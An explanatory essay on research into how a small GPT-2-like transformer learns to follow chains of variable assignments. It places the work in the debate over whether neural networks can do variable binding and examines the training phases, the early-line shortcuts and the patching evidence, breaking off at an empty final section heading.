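# Raphaël Millière's work on how transformers learn variable binding

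## What is variable binding, and why was it doubted that neural networks could learn it?

Variable binding is the linking of a variable to a value so that a system can look up or change the value while the variable's name stays the same. Digital computers are designed to do this. Artificial neural networks, which consist of many simple units joined by adjustable connections, have no built-in part for it, and since the 1980s a number of philosophers and psychologists have argued that such networks cannot explain how people think. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025), Yiwei Wu, Atticus Geiger and the philosopher Raphaël Millière addressed this dispute with an experiment. They trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to look up variables in short programs, and it learned to do so almost without error.

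### Binding in a computer and in a sentence

A program of three lines is enough to show what binding involves:

```
k = 2
j = k
#j:
```

The top line binds k to the number 2, the middle line binds j to k, and the last line is a query for the value of j. The line that defines j contains no number, so finding j's value requires going from j to k and then from k to 2. Finding a variable's value, if necessary by following a chain of assignments like this one, is called dereferencing.

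An ordinary computer does both jobs with addressable memory. Each variable name stands for an address, and the memory cell at that address holds the variable's value. The line k = 2 writes a 2 into k's cell. For j = k, the machine can copy the content of k's cell into j's, or it can store k's address there and follow it when the query comes. Either way, the instructions for reading and writing stay the same whatever the cells contain. Wu and colleagues stress this because it means the system doesn't need a separate computation for every possible input. With 26 letters for names and ten digits for values, there are already 6,500 programs of the form above, and a system that memorised its answers would need an entry for each.

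Understanding sentences seems to require something similar. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". Both sentences have the same roles, lover and beloved, and the same two people, but they pair them differently. If the roles are variables and the people are values, the second sentence swaps the bindings of the first. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum use this pair of sentences to explain what they call role-filler independence in *The Best Game in Town*, which defends the view that much of thought has a language-like format. The role of agent stays the same whoever fills it, and John remains the same constituent whichever role he fills.

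The underlying idea is compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) recounts a thought experiment by the philosopher Gareth Evans that shows why it is hard to tell from the outside whether a speaker relies on this principle. In the thought experiment, a language has ten names and ten predicates, which form a hundred possible sentences. One speaker knows the twenty words and how to combine them, while another has learned the hundred sentences one at a time. Both behave alike on those sentences. One can tell them apart by teaching both a sentence with a new name and testing who then understands that name with the other predicates. In principle, one could also examine the speakers' internal states, which is far easier with an artificial network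 than with a person.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn used observations of this kind to argue against connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks. They favoured a classical architecture, which computes by applying rules to discrete symbols held in addressable memory, as a digital computer does. Their own definition is more abstract and has two requirements. Complex mental representations must have parts that are themselves representations, and mental processes must depend on how those parts fit together. A rule that takes any expression of the form "P and Q" and writes down "P" meets the second requirement because it applies to the expression's form, however long or complicated P is.

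In the networks Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind, a node labelled "A and B" might excite another node labelled "A". The labels are there to help the researcher. The first node does not contain the second, and the network would run the same way if someone erased or swapped the labels. Fodor and Pylyshyn built their case on this contrast.

1. Thought is systematic. People who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, and nobody meets a mind with one ability and not the other.
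2. A theory of cognition must explain why minds are like this. It is not enough that someone could wire up a systematic network, because the same materials allow a network that represents one of the two thoughts and not its converse.
3. Representations made of shared parts, together with processes that respond to their structure, supply the explanation. A mind that has the parts and the means of combining them has both thoughts.
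4. Connectionist networks, taken as theories of cognition, have no such parts. They have nodes that excite or inhibit one another, so they leave systematicity unexplained.
5. Engineers can build symbols and rules out of network units. In that case, however, the classical description explains the thinking, and the network describes what the classical system runs on.

Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore argued that a neural network either fails to explain systematicity or merely implements a classical architecture. They did not object to studying implementation. They compared it to the study of molecules, since people who study molecules do not claim to have a new theory of geology without rocks and rivers.

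In his 2024 survey, *Philosophy of cognitive science in the age of deep learning*, Millière says connectionists have usually resisted the argument in one of two ways. Some doubt its first premise, since human thought may be less regular than classicists suppose and it would be unfair to hold networks to a higher standard than people. Others accept that thought has structure but deny that only a classical system can have it. If they are right, a network could contain real constituents without implementing a classical system, and the argument's step from structure to implementation would fail. Fodor and Pylyshyn saw little promise in this idea in 1988, when by their account nobody had a serious proposal for putting constituent structure into a connectionist network.

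### Marcus's demand and Smolensky's reply

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in papers from the late 1990s and in his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), focused the challenge on binding. He asked for operations over variables, which are rules that apply to whatever value a variable has. "Say the first word again" is such a rule. It works as well for a new word as for a familiar one. Wu and colleagues count Marcus among the theorists who grant that neural networks could in principle behave systematically, but hold that any network that did so would just be implementing a classical architecture with explicit binding operations.

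By then connectionists had a worked-out method of binding. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, says that his work began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Most earlier networks had given each variable its own pool of units, called a register. NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English, had seven registers, one for each of seven neighbouring letters. Smolensky considered registers unnatural in a connectionist model, whose strength comes from spreading each piece of information over many units. He wanted to spread out the variables as well as their values.

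His method represents both as vectors, that is, as lists of numbers, and binds them by multiplication. The tensor product of a vector v and a vector w, written v ⊗ w, consists of every product of an element of v with an element of w. To store several bindings at once, one adds the products together. Suppose that John is (2, 1), Mary is (1, 3), the role of lover is (1, 1) and the role of beloved is (1, −1). Then "John loves Mary" comes out as follows, with a semicolon between the two rows of each product:

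```
John ⊗ lover     =  [ 2   2 ;  1   1 ]
Mary ⊗ beloved   =  [ 1  −1 ;  3  −3 ]
sum              =  [ 3   1 ;  4  −2 ]
```

"Mary loves John" yields [3 −1; 4 2], a different pattern built from the same vectors. To find the lover in the original sentence, we multiply each row of its sum by the lover vector entry by entry, add the products, and halve the total. The top row gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and the bottom row gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1, which together are the vector for John. Retrieval is exact if the network has enough units for the number of bindings, and it degrades gradually beyond that point. Smolensky's scheme also lets a value serve as a variable, as k does in the three-line program.

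Classicists such as Quilty-Dunn and colleagues still object that tensor products simulate compositionality without preserving the identity of the original elements, and so give up role-filler independence. In the example, John's vector (2, 1) does not appear in the sum and has to be computed from it. The objection holds if a part must be literally present whenever the whole is, as Fodor and Pylyshyn required. It has much less force against the claim that a network using such vectors could behave systematically, since the network can recover John's vector whenever it is needed.

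Smolensky's paper showed that a network could represent bindings using an operation he had designed, but not that training would lead a network to such an operation. He remarked that the learning rules of the time did not seem powerful enough for a network to acquire representations of linguistic structure on its own.

### The residual stream as a memory

A transformer processes its input as a sequence of tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or single characters. At each token's position it keeps a vector called the residual stream. Each layer in the network's stack reads from these vectors, computes something, and adds the result back, so later layers can use what earlier ones added.

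Attention heads are the parts of a layer that carry information from one position to another. A head computes a vector called a query from the stream at the current position, and a vector called a key from the stream at each position it can draw on. The better a key matches the query, the more the key's position contributes to what the head adds at the current position. In the type of transformer Wu and colleagues trained, information can flow only from earlier tokens to later ones.

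In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner describe the residual stream as functionally analogous to an addressable memory. The vector at each position is large, and each head uses only a small subspace of it, which need not overlap with those used by other heads. One subspace can hold the identity of the token at that position while another holds the identity of its neighbour. One head writes to a subspace, and a head in a later layer reads from it. The match between query and key serves as an address, though a less exact one than a computer's, which picks out a single cell. A head takes a weighted average over positions, and the weight may fall almost entirely on one position or spread over several.

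### Millière's hypothesis before the experiment

The best-known case of such reading and writing is the induction head, which Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022. It continues a pattern that has already occurred in the input. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the mechanism raises the probability of "sat". In general terms the input has the form A B ... A and the predicted next token is B. Millière and Buckner break the process into two steps, carried out by heads in successive layers:

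1. At the position of B, a head in the earlier layer attends to the token just before it and writes that token's identity, A, into a subspace reserved for "the previous token".
2. At the second A, a head in the later layer searches the earlier positions for one whose previous-token subspace matches A. It finds the position of B, copies B's identity to the current position, and so makes B the likelier next token.

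Neither step depends on what A and B are, or on whether the pair occurred in the training data. Millière and Buckner therefore compare the previous-token subspace to a variable in a classical program, since the slot stays the same while its content changes with the input.

In his 2024 survey, Millière writes that research on the inner workings of trained networks suggests they can acquire a mechanism for variable binding, and he gives induction heads as an example. He calls the binding "fuzzy" because it relies on vector subspaces that are "not always functionally equivalent to discrete memory slots", so role-filler independence in these networks comes in degrees. He concludes that modern networks can compute over representations with real constituent structure, but that this structure is non-classical. He argues that calling this structure a language of thought would empty that hypothesis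 of content. His position is a version of the reply that accepts that networks have constituent structure but denies that they merely implement a classical system. In the abstract of a talk at the Australian National University (ANU), he states more boldly that the dilemma is a false dichotomy and that networks compose their representations through "a form of fuzzy variable binding enabled by attention mechanisms".

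Induction heads are suggestive but weak evidence for so general a claim. They perform a single lookup, from a token to the one that followed it last time. To answer the query in the three-line program, a network must use the result of one lookup as the starting point of the next, whichever letters the program contains. The survey also drew on other researchers' experiments, most of which examined networks after training. Davies and colleagues, for instance, had traced the retrieval of variables' values in LLaMA-13B, a language model from Meta, to nine attention heads and one other component. Such experiments locate a mechanism but do not explain how the network acquired it.

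Millière took up that problem with Yiwei Wu and Atticus Geiger, two researchers from the Pr(Ai)²R Group. They asked how a neural network develops the capacity for variable binding during training. Millière, who works on the philosophy of mind and artificial intelligence, was then at Macquarie University in Sydney and joined the University of Oxford in 2025. Geiger is known for causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a simple description of a computation matches the causal structure of a network.

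## What was the transformer trained to do, and how did it learn the task?

Wu and colleagues needed a task that a network could learn only by following chains of assignments from one variable to the next. They generated 500,000 short programs in a Python-like notation, each ending with a query about one variable, and trained the network to continue each program with that variable's value.

### The programs

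Every program has 16 lines of assignments and a query on line 17. The variables are the 26 lowercase letters. The right-hand side of an assignment is either a digit from 0 to 9 or another letter. The network receives the program as a string of single characters. Each assignment takes four characters, including the line break, and the query takes three, so a program has 67 characters and the correct answer is the 68th.

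Wu and colleagues illustrate the format with a shortened sample of six assignments:

```
a = 1
b = a
d = 2
e = d
c = b
f = e
#c:
```

To find c, one goes from c to b, then to a, then to 1. Each assignment in the chain is one hop, so this query has three. Its root value, the number at the end of the chain, is on line 1. The assignments to d, e and f form a distractor, a chain that does not determine the answer.

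If the last line were #f: instead, the path would run from f to e to d to 2, and the assignments to a, b and c would become the distractor. This query also has three hops. A network that followed the line-1 heuristic, always answering with the number on the first line, would get #c right and #f wrong.

Some distractors branch off from the queried chain. If the sample also had the line g = b, the chain from g would join the chain from c at b, and both would end in 1. As long as a program assigns each variable only once, such a branch has the same root value as the queried chain, so a network that confused the two would still answer correctly. Only an independent chain, like the one from f to 2, can lead to a wrong number. According to Variable Scope, the interactive website that accompanies the paper, the most recent assignment counts if a program assigns a variable more than once.

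### How the sampling rule shaped the task

The researchers built each program line by line. Line 1 always contains a digit on its right-hand side because there are no earlier variables. Each later line has a 30% chance of a digit and a 70% chance of a variable from an earlier line. A line that refers to a variable extends a chain, and the probability of extending a given chain is proportional to the cube of its length. If a program has chains of one, two and three assignments, their weights are 1, 8 and 27, so a line that refers to a variable extends the longest chain three times out of four. The researchers used the same weighting to choose the variable for the query. They then rejected some programs so that queries with one, two, three and four hops were equally common.

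Wu and colleagues settled on this procedure after early experiments in which simpler sampling let networks solve the task by shortcuts. Without the weighting, for instance, a network could find the longest chain and answer with its root value. The cubic rule makes distractors long as well. In one full-length example on Variable Scope, a chain of seven assignments leads from o to the number 7, but the query asks for h, whose own line is h = 3, so answering from the longest chain would wrongly give 7.

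But the same rule made another shortcut effective. A chain that starts on line 1 has the most lines in which to grow, and longer chains are more likely to be extended. If the chain already has three assignments when a new digit starts a second one, the odds of extending the first rather than the second are 27 to 1. Long chains therefore tend to have their root values near the top of the program. Three quarters of the queries have two or more hops, so a network can often find the right number on the first lines without using the query.

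### The network and its training

The network resembles GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, but is smaller. It has 37.8 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and 12 layers, each with 8 attention heads. Its residual stream holds 512 numbers at each position. The researchers trained the network from scratch, so it had no earlier exposure to ordinary text or code that might have taught it what an equals sign means.

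The training set contained 450,000 programs, with another 49,000 kept for testing and 1,000 for validation. The network went through the training set 15 times in steps of 64 programs, or about 105,000 steps in all. It had to predict every character of each program, not just the answer, from the characters before it, as language models do with text. Training could do little to improve most of these predictions because the letters and digits in the assignments are largely random. Apart from the punctuation, the answer is the only character that the preceding ones fully determine.

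Memorising whole programs would not have helped the network on the test set. There are more than 10^20 ways to choose the 16 letters on the left-hand sides alone, so a new program almost never matches one from training. But a network can do well on new programs by using a crude rule, and this network did so for a while during training.

### Three phases of learning

Up to step 800, the network answered about 12% of the test queries correctly, little better than the 10% expected from guessing digits at random. It had learned that a digit follows the final colon, but not which one, and its preferences among the digits were uneven and unstable. By then it had processed about 51,000 programs, a ninth of the training set. The training schedule may partly explain this slow start. The learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, rose gradually from zero over the first 750 steps, and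 the first jump in accuracy came soon afterwards.

That jump took accuracy to 56%, where it stayed for most of the time until step 14,000, or almost two passes through the training set. Wu and colleagues attribute the plateau to the line-1 heuristic and a similar rule for line 2, which applies if that line contains a number. Accuracy rose above 90% on programs with the answer on line 1 and reached about 65% on programs with the answer on line 2. The two rules conflict whenever lines 1 and 2 contain different numbers, which may be one reason for the lower figure.

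The results for different chain lengths support this explanation. In this phase the network did better on longer chains. That would be expected if it was taking its answers from the top of the program, because the root values of long chains are usually there, while the answer to a one-hop query can be on any line. A system that follows chains should instead do best on one-hop queries, since the answer is right next to the queried variable.

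Accuracy then climbed from 56% to 99%, and by the end of training it exceeded 99.9%, or fewer than 50 errors on the 49,000 test programs. It improved on all four chain lengths and on answers on every line. Wu and colleagues date the start of this third phase to step 34,000 in the text of their paper, but to step 14,000 on Variable Scope, which is also where the paper's plots mark the start of the rise. With either date, the network went through the training data at least once more after finding the early-line rules before its accuracy rose above what those rules allowed.

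The sampling rule explains why answering from the top of the program paid off, but not why following chains took so much longer to learn. In *Syntax vs. Semantics*, Zhao and Du (2026) propose a general reason for such delays and cite the work of Wu and colleagues as an example. They argue that frequent, easy patterns dominate the adjustments early in training, and that once attention settles on those patterns, almost no learning signal reaches the connections between variables. They tested this on a small transformer trained on artificial code. The network learned the connections sooner when they blocked the adjustments that came from punctuation and keywords, and later when they added noise to the adjustments that came from variables. However, the competing pattern in their experiments was the code's syntax, whereas the line-1 heuristic concerns a number's position. Their account is a plausible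 explanation of the plateau at 56%, but they did not test it on that network.

### Tests on unfamiliar programs

The test programs were new, but they had the same length and the same range of hops as the training programs, so a network could score well on them using a shortcut that works only within that format. Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in *Seeing to Generalize*. They trained a 12-layer transformer on texts that link colours to shapes and shapes to labelled items, then asked which item belonged to a given colour. Like a two-hop query, this takes two lookups. The network made no errors on texts with up to eight objects, the most in its training data, but its average accuracy on longer texts was 37.2%. It had learned to rely almost entirely on the objects' positions in the text.

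Wu and colleagues ran four checks. First they repeated the training with different random seeds, which change the network's starting state. All six runs, including the original, went through the same three phases at similar points, although some converged a little faster, so the phases were probably not an accident of one starting state. But all six networks learned from programs with the same bias towards early answers, so we can't tell from these runs whether a network would go through an early-line phase without that bias.

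For the next check, the authors withheld 26 of the 260 possible pairings of a letter with a digit from training and put them in the test set. If k = 7 was among them, the training data paired k with other digits and 7 with other letters, but k = 7 appeared only in the test set. The network's accuracy followed almost the same curve as before and ended at about the same level. A network that had learned each pairing separately would have failed on the withheld ones, like the memorising speaker in Evans's thought experiment. The check is narrower than Evans's, since both parts of each new pairing had already appeared in training and the authors did not withhold pairings of two letters, such as j = k.

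Wu and colleagues also varied program length from 2 to 25 lines. When the answer was on line 2 or later, accuracy remained high across these lengths. A rule tied to fixed positions in a 16-line program could not achieve this, so the result is good evidence that the network had learned a general procedure for following the queried variable's chain to its value. When the answer was on line 1, accuracy fell sharply for programs with fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to the line-1 heuristic, which the trained network still used.

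The drop reverses which kind of query the network handles better. In the second phase of training, it would tend to get queries like `#c` right and queries like `#f` wrong. If the fully trained network were given the sample as printed, with six assignments, `#f` would be in the group it did well on and `#c` in the group it did badly on. Even the program `k = 2, j = k, #j:`, which is about as simple as a chain of assignments can be, is in the second group.

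Finally, the authors tested the network on queries with up to 13 hops, although it had trained on queries with at most four. Accuracy was high at every number of hops when the answer was far enough down the program, but it declined with additional hops when the answer was at the top. The authors are inconsistent about where the boundary lies. Their main discussion of this test reports high accuracy for answers anywhere beyond line 1, but the caption to their plot includes line 2 among the weak cases and reports high accuracy only beyond it.

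Success at 13 hops rules out a mechanism with a separate learned routine for each of the four chain lengths in the training set. It is weaker evidence that the network can ignore distractors in programs with chains this long. A 13-hop chain takes up 13 lines, so if the test programs kept to the usual 16 assignments, only three lines were left for anything else, and any independent distractor chain was far shorter than the queried one. The network could then have found the right number by answering from the longest chain, the shortcut that the training programs were designed to defeat.

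## How does the trained model find a variable's value?

The network's accuracy on new programs shows that it can follow chains of assignments, but not how. To find out, Wu and colleagues changed the network's activations while it processed a program and checked whether its answer changed.

### Probes and interventions

An easier method is to use a probe, a separate classifier trained to predict a piece of information from the activations. However, a probe might recover a variable's value from activations that have no effect on the answer. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might work out the word from the ripples, but this wouldn't show that the pond represents the word.

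They list three conditions that an activation pattern must meet to represent something. It must carry information about the thing, it must influence behaviour in a way that suits the task, and the network must be able to get the thing wrong. A successful probe is evidence only for the first condition. Testing the second requires an intervention.

Wu and colleagues used interchange interventions, also known as patching. Take a program that contains these lines among its 16 assignments:

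```
b = 8
q = b
z = q
#z:
```

One intervention on this program works as follows.

1. The researchers make a copy of the program with a different root value, say b = 3. The correct answer to the copy is 3.
2. They run the network on the copy and save its activations.
3. They run the network on the original program, but replace the activations at one place with the saved ones. The place might be the residual stream at the second b, in q = b, as it enters layer 8.
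4. The later layers run as usual. If the network now answers 3, the replaced vector carried the root value and the later layers used it.

The two programs differ in one character, so any change in the answer must come from the root value. The researchers could map where the number travels by repeating the procedure at other places and on other programs. The map doesn't show how the network matches the b on one line with the b on another, because both programs have the same letters.

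### The route from the number to the answer

Since information flows only from left to right, the right-hand side of a line is the first place where both sides of the assignment are available. In the example, patching had a strong effect at the right-hand sides of the three assignments, at the queried z and at the final colon.

Wu and colleagues then patched individual attention heads, using only programs with the answer below line 2. They name each head by its layer and its number within the layer, so 6.5 is head 5 of layer 6. Applied to the example, their results give this route:

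| Stage | The number moves from | to | Main heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop | 8 in `b = 8` | the right-hand b in `q = b` | 6.5, and to a lesser extent 7.7 |
| Second hop | the right-hand b in `q = b` | the right-hand q in `z = q` | 7.2, 8.3, 9.4 |
| Third hop | the right-hand q in `z = q` | z in the query | 7.2, 8.3, 9.4 |
| Output | z in the query | the colon | 11.2, 11.3, 11.7 |

Patching the residual stream gave a matching layer-by-layer sequence. The number mattered at its own position in layer 6, at right-hand sides further along the chain in layers 7 to 9, and at the queried variable in layer 10.

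On this route, the network copies b's value at `q = b` instead of storing a reference to b, so the line `z = q` already holds an 8 when the query arrives. The assignment lines come before the query, so their activations can't depend on it and would be the same if the last line were `#q:`. The network must therefore copy values along distractor chains too, and it can select the relevant value only once it reaches the query.

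Head 8.3 contributes to both the second and the third hop. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that the network uses similar representations at different hops and positions. If each line stored its number in its own format, one head could hardly copy numbers between different pairs of lines. The network therefore seems to have learned an operation it can reuse, although the reuse is partial, since head 6.5 matters mainly for the first hop. Head 8.3 also can't carry the same number through two hops in a row, because all heads in a layer read the residual stream before any of them adds to it. The next hop has to happen in a later layer.

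The researchers could trace the number only part of the way through 4-hop programs. When they averaged over these programs, they lost the signal after the second assignment in the chain, counting from the number. When they followed selected positions during training, they found only weak effects further along. Yet the network answers 4-hop queries almost perfectly, so the number must reach the colon in a way that patching one position at a time doesn't reveal. It may travel by two paths at once, so that changing one would leave the original number intact on the other.

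### Separate subspaces for names and numbers

To copy the right number, a head needs to find the line that defines a variable. Wu and colleagues therefore looked for the variable's name and its number in the residual stream at the right-hand side of each line in the queried chain. They left out programs with the answer on line 1.

They first reduced the stream's 512 dimensions to 256 with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Then they trained two classifiers on these components, with a penalty that pushed each to rely on only a few. The classifier for the number on the right-hand side selected 10 components, and the one for the variable name on the left-hand side selected 26.

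These classifiers are probes, so on their own they show only that the information is present. The researchers then swapped just the selected components between an original and a counterfactual program. The answer changed as predicted in 92.17% of swaps of the 10 number components and 87.08% of swaps of the 26 name components. Both rates are well below the network's normal accuracy, so either these 36 components leave out something the network uses or the swaps disturb it in other ways.

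The name components help explain how the network finds the right line. At the end of b = 8, one subspace holds the name b and another holds the number 8. When the network reaches q = b, a head can search earlier positions for the name b and copy the number stored there. In this sense, the residual stream works as an addressable memory, where the position at the end of a line acts as a memory cell, the name is its address and the number is its content.

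Wu and colleagues also tested whether the network keeps a complete table of variables and updates it after every line, as a person running the program on paper might. They trained linear probes to read the table from the residual stream at each line break. The best probe identified 30.87% of the values of assigned variables and 8.90% of complete tables. Most of that 8.90% could come from the first line break, where the table has only one entry. A probe that was right there in every program and wrong everywhere else would score 6.25% over the 16 line breaks.

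The failed probes are evidence against a complete table of bindings in one place, at least in a form that a linear probe can read. They are compatible with an addressable memory, in which each binding stays at the position of its own line and no single vector collects them all, just as no cell in a computer's memory contains a copy of all the others. This is a better explanation than the authors' conclusion that the network tracks only the bindings it needs. That conclusion can't be true of the assignment lines, because nothing there yet indicates which variable the program will query.

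### What became of the early heuristics

Wu and colleagues repeated the patching on versions of the network saved during training. They treated successful patching at the final colon in layer 2 as a sign of the early-line rules, because a number that reaches the colon by that layer can't have been passed along the chain. In programs with the answer on line 1, patching this position succeeded more than 80% of the time throughout training, even after the general mechanism had developed. In programs with the answer on line 2, it worked only early in training.

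The authors conclude from this that the network builds its general mechanism on top of its heuristics instead of replacing them. Their results support this for the line-1 heuristic, but the general mechanism replaced the line-2 heuristic.

The fully trained network's failures on line-1 answers in programs of unfamiliar length also suggest that the general mechanism and the heuristic handle different programs. If the general mechanism reliably retrieved numbers from line 1, it could have given the right answer where the heuristic failed. It seems to have developed mainly for the programs that the heuristic got wrong. The network has both procedures, but the experiments do not show that one is made from parts of the other, or what decides between them when their answers differ.

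Wu and colleagues say the heuristic's survival challenges the usual account of grokking, in which a network fits its training data early and learns to handle new examples much later, often suddenly. Millière and Buckner describe a well-known study of grokking by Neel Nanda and colleagues, who trained small transformers on modular addition, in which sums wrap around as hours do on a clock. The networks first memorised the training examples, then gradually formed a general procedure that treats numbers as rotations. In a final clean-up phase, weight decay, which steadily shrinks a network's weights during training, removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on new sums rose abruptly.

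There was less reason for a clean-up in the variable-binding network. Unlike memorised sums, which are useless for new sums, the line-1 heuristic gives the correct answer to any new program of the usual length whose root value is on line 1. Weight decay was also very weak. Wu and colleagues set it to 0.0001, with a learning rate that peaked at 0.0001 and then fell to zero. The standard PyTorch version of their optimiser multiplies the two figures, so weight decay would shrink an unused weight by only about 0.05% over all of training. The heuristic's survival is therefore weak evidence that it would withstand the stronger weight decay that Nanda and colleagues used.

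### How far to trust the interventions

The authors traced the heads and subspaces in only one network. They compared only the accuracy curves for the runs with other random seeds, so another network might use different heads or a different route.

Patching can also mislead, especially when researchers replace only part of a vector. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates this "interpretability illusion" with a toy network of three units. Suppose units 1 and 3 copy the input, unit 2 is always 0, and the output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3, so unit 1 has no effect on the output. An input of 1 sets the units to (1, 0, 1) and gives an output of 1, while an input of 3 sets them to (3, 0, 3) and gives an output of 3.

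Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in, from the run on 3, only the direction in which units 1 and 2 increase together. The patch spreads the difference in unit 1 over both units, so the units become (2, 1, 1) and the output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. The patch produces this output through unit 2, which plays no part in the network's normal operation, but the result looks as if the patch had found where the network stores its input.

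The way Wu and colleagues chose their components gives some protection, because principal component analysis finds directions that vary. It would leave out a unit that is always 0, though not necessarily one that varies slightly. A related risk is that interventions can produce activations unlike those that occur naturally, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found for all three common methods they examined in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but if the unusual activations open a hidden pathway, they can make a false hypothesis appear correct. Wu and colleagues do not report a check for this.

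Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, studied another result, that patching part of a vector can change the output more than patching all of it. In one example, a language model reads a film review, and patching in a single learned direction from a second review moves its answer three times as far as switching to that review. They show that, to a first approximation, the effects of separate parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect, and methods that train a direction to have a large effect tend to pick out such parts. This is less of a concern for the swaps by Wu and colleagues, who chose components by how well those components predicted names and numbers. It is even less of a concern for the hop-by-hop route, because there they replaced the whole residual stream vector at a position,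 without training a direction.

Reliably identifying a network's important components is not enough to explain how it works, as Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator*. A stricter standard is causal abstraction, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) set out in *Causal Abstraction*. To apply it, researchers write down an algorithm and assign each of its variables to a part of the network. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if intervening on a variable always has the same effect as intervening on the matching part.

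Geiger and colleagues' main example is a task with two pairs of shapes, in which the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for whether the second does. Suppose the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "false". If we set the second variable to the value it has for an input whose second pair matches, the algorithm's answer changes to "true". Swapping the four units that correspond to this variable must change the network's answer in the same way. There are only 81 inputs, so they could check every such swap in a small network they had built by hand. For larger networks, researchers report the proportion of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree.

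High agreement isn't conclusive either. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the mapping between them can be arbitrarily complex. They even reached 100% agreement with language models with random weights. The test is informative only if researchers restrict the mapping, for instance to linear subspaces like those Wu and colleagues found.

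Wu and colleagues do not test a complete algorithm in their study of variable binding, or discuss this gap, although Geiger is an author of both papers. Such a test might use the rule "on each line, look up the right-hand side and store the result under the name on the left". It would match each line's stored result to a place in the network, then compare the rule with the network under many swaps, including swaps in the middle of chains and several at once. Changing root values, names and numbers separately tests parts of this rule, but not whether the parts together account for the network's answers.

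The authors also don't explain how the network could answer queries with 13 hops. Each hop on the route they traced moves the number from one position to another, and one more step moves it to the colon. A 13-hop query would need 14 steps, each in a later layer than the one before, but the network has only 12 layers. Even four hops barely fit, since they use layers 6 to 9 before the number reaches the queried variable in layer 10.

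The network may have used a shortcut, such as answering from the longest chain. It could also have shortened the chains by copying references as well as numbers. At z = q, for example, it could copy the b from q = b, so that z pointed directly to b. If the network did this on every line at once, each round would double the distance covered, and four rounds would cover 16 hops. Zhao and Du predict a step of this kind for a chain with two links, where a position copies the content of the next link so that a later layer can fetch the value directly. Wu and colleagues report patching only for programs with up to four hops, so their results cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

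## What does this evidence show about the cognition of language models?

Even with these gaps, the interventions support the claim that a small transformer learned to carry a number along a chain of assignments. Millière uses this result in a larger dispute about whether language models ever follow rules or only match patterns from their training data. He develops the argument in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), a survey written with Buckner, and in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (2026), written with Rathkopf.

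1. A model's training objective does not settle what the trained model does.
2. Its behaviour is better evidence but can mislead in both directions. A model may succeed by a shortcut, or fail at a task it has the capacity to perform.
3. Whether a model follows a rule or matches patterns depends on the internal processes that produce its answers.
4. Interventions test claims about those processes, so they bear on the dispute.

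### Why look inside a model?

A model's training objective does not completely describe what the model does. The variable-binding network had the same objective throughout training, but at step 10,000 it took its answers from the top of the program, and by the end it followed chains of variable assignments. Some critics argue that because language models learn by predicting the next token, they do nothing else and so cannot reason. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy. These critics also overlook the later training in which developers tune models for other purposes.

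The next step relies on a distinction between performance and competence. Performance is how well a system's behaviour meets the standard for success at a task. Competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, and a competent student may fail because of nerves. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers readily accept that a language model can succeed without competence, but seldom consider that it may fail despite having it. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that failure always reveals a lack of competence.

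One of their examples comes from Hu and Frank, who tested language models' sensitivity to grammar. Asking a model whether "Every child has studied" is better than "Every child have studied" often gave worse results than comparing the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences. Answering the question also required the skill of making explicit judgements about sentences.

Failure can also come from a competing process inside the model, which Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic interference. In the networks that learned modular addition, memorised answers continued to interfere with the results after a general procedure had formed. Similarly, when the variable-binding network fails on a short program such as `k = 2, j = k, #j:`, the line-1 heuristic may be interfering with a general mechanism that can find the 2. Or the mechanism may never have learned to read line 1. Researchers could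 distinguish these explanations by blocking the heuristic's early route to the colon and checking whether the network then answers 2, a test that Wu and colleagues do not report.

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think we can ascribe mental states to language models without examining their internal workings. As Millière and Buckner present their view, people reliably recognise when someone has answered a question, and the same everyday practice leads them to say, literally, that language models answer questions. On this view, the practice gives us initial justification for believing that the models do answer questions. Answering makes sense as an action only if the one who answers has suitable beliefs and intentions, so we have the same justification for ascribing those to the models.

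This view conflicts with Millière's if a discovery about a model's mechanism can overturn such an ascription. A thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block suggests that it can. Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up every reply in a giant table. Learning about the table seems a good reason to stop saying that the machine reasons. Cappelen and Dever's supporters could reply that well-chosen questions expose most shortcuts, as programs of unfamiliar length exposed the line-1 heuristic. But that method works best when researchers control the training data. When a model is trained on much of the internet, researchers can't easily tell which questions are new to it, so they can learn more from interventions.

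### Does the network compose like a classical system?

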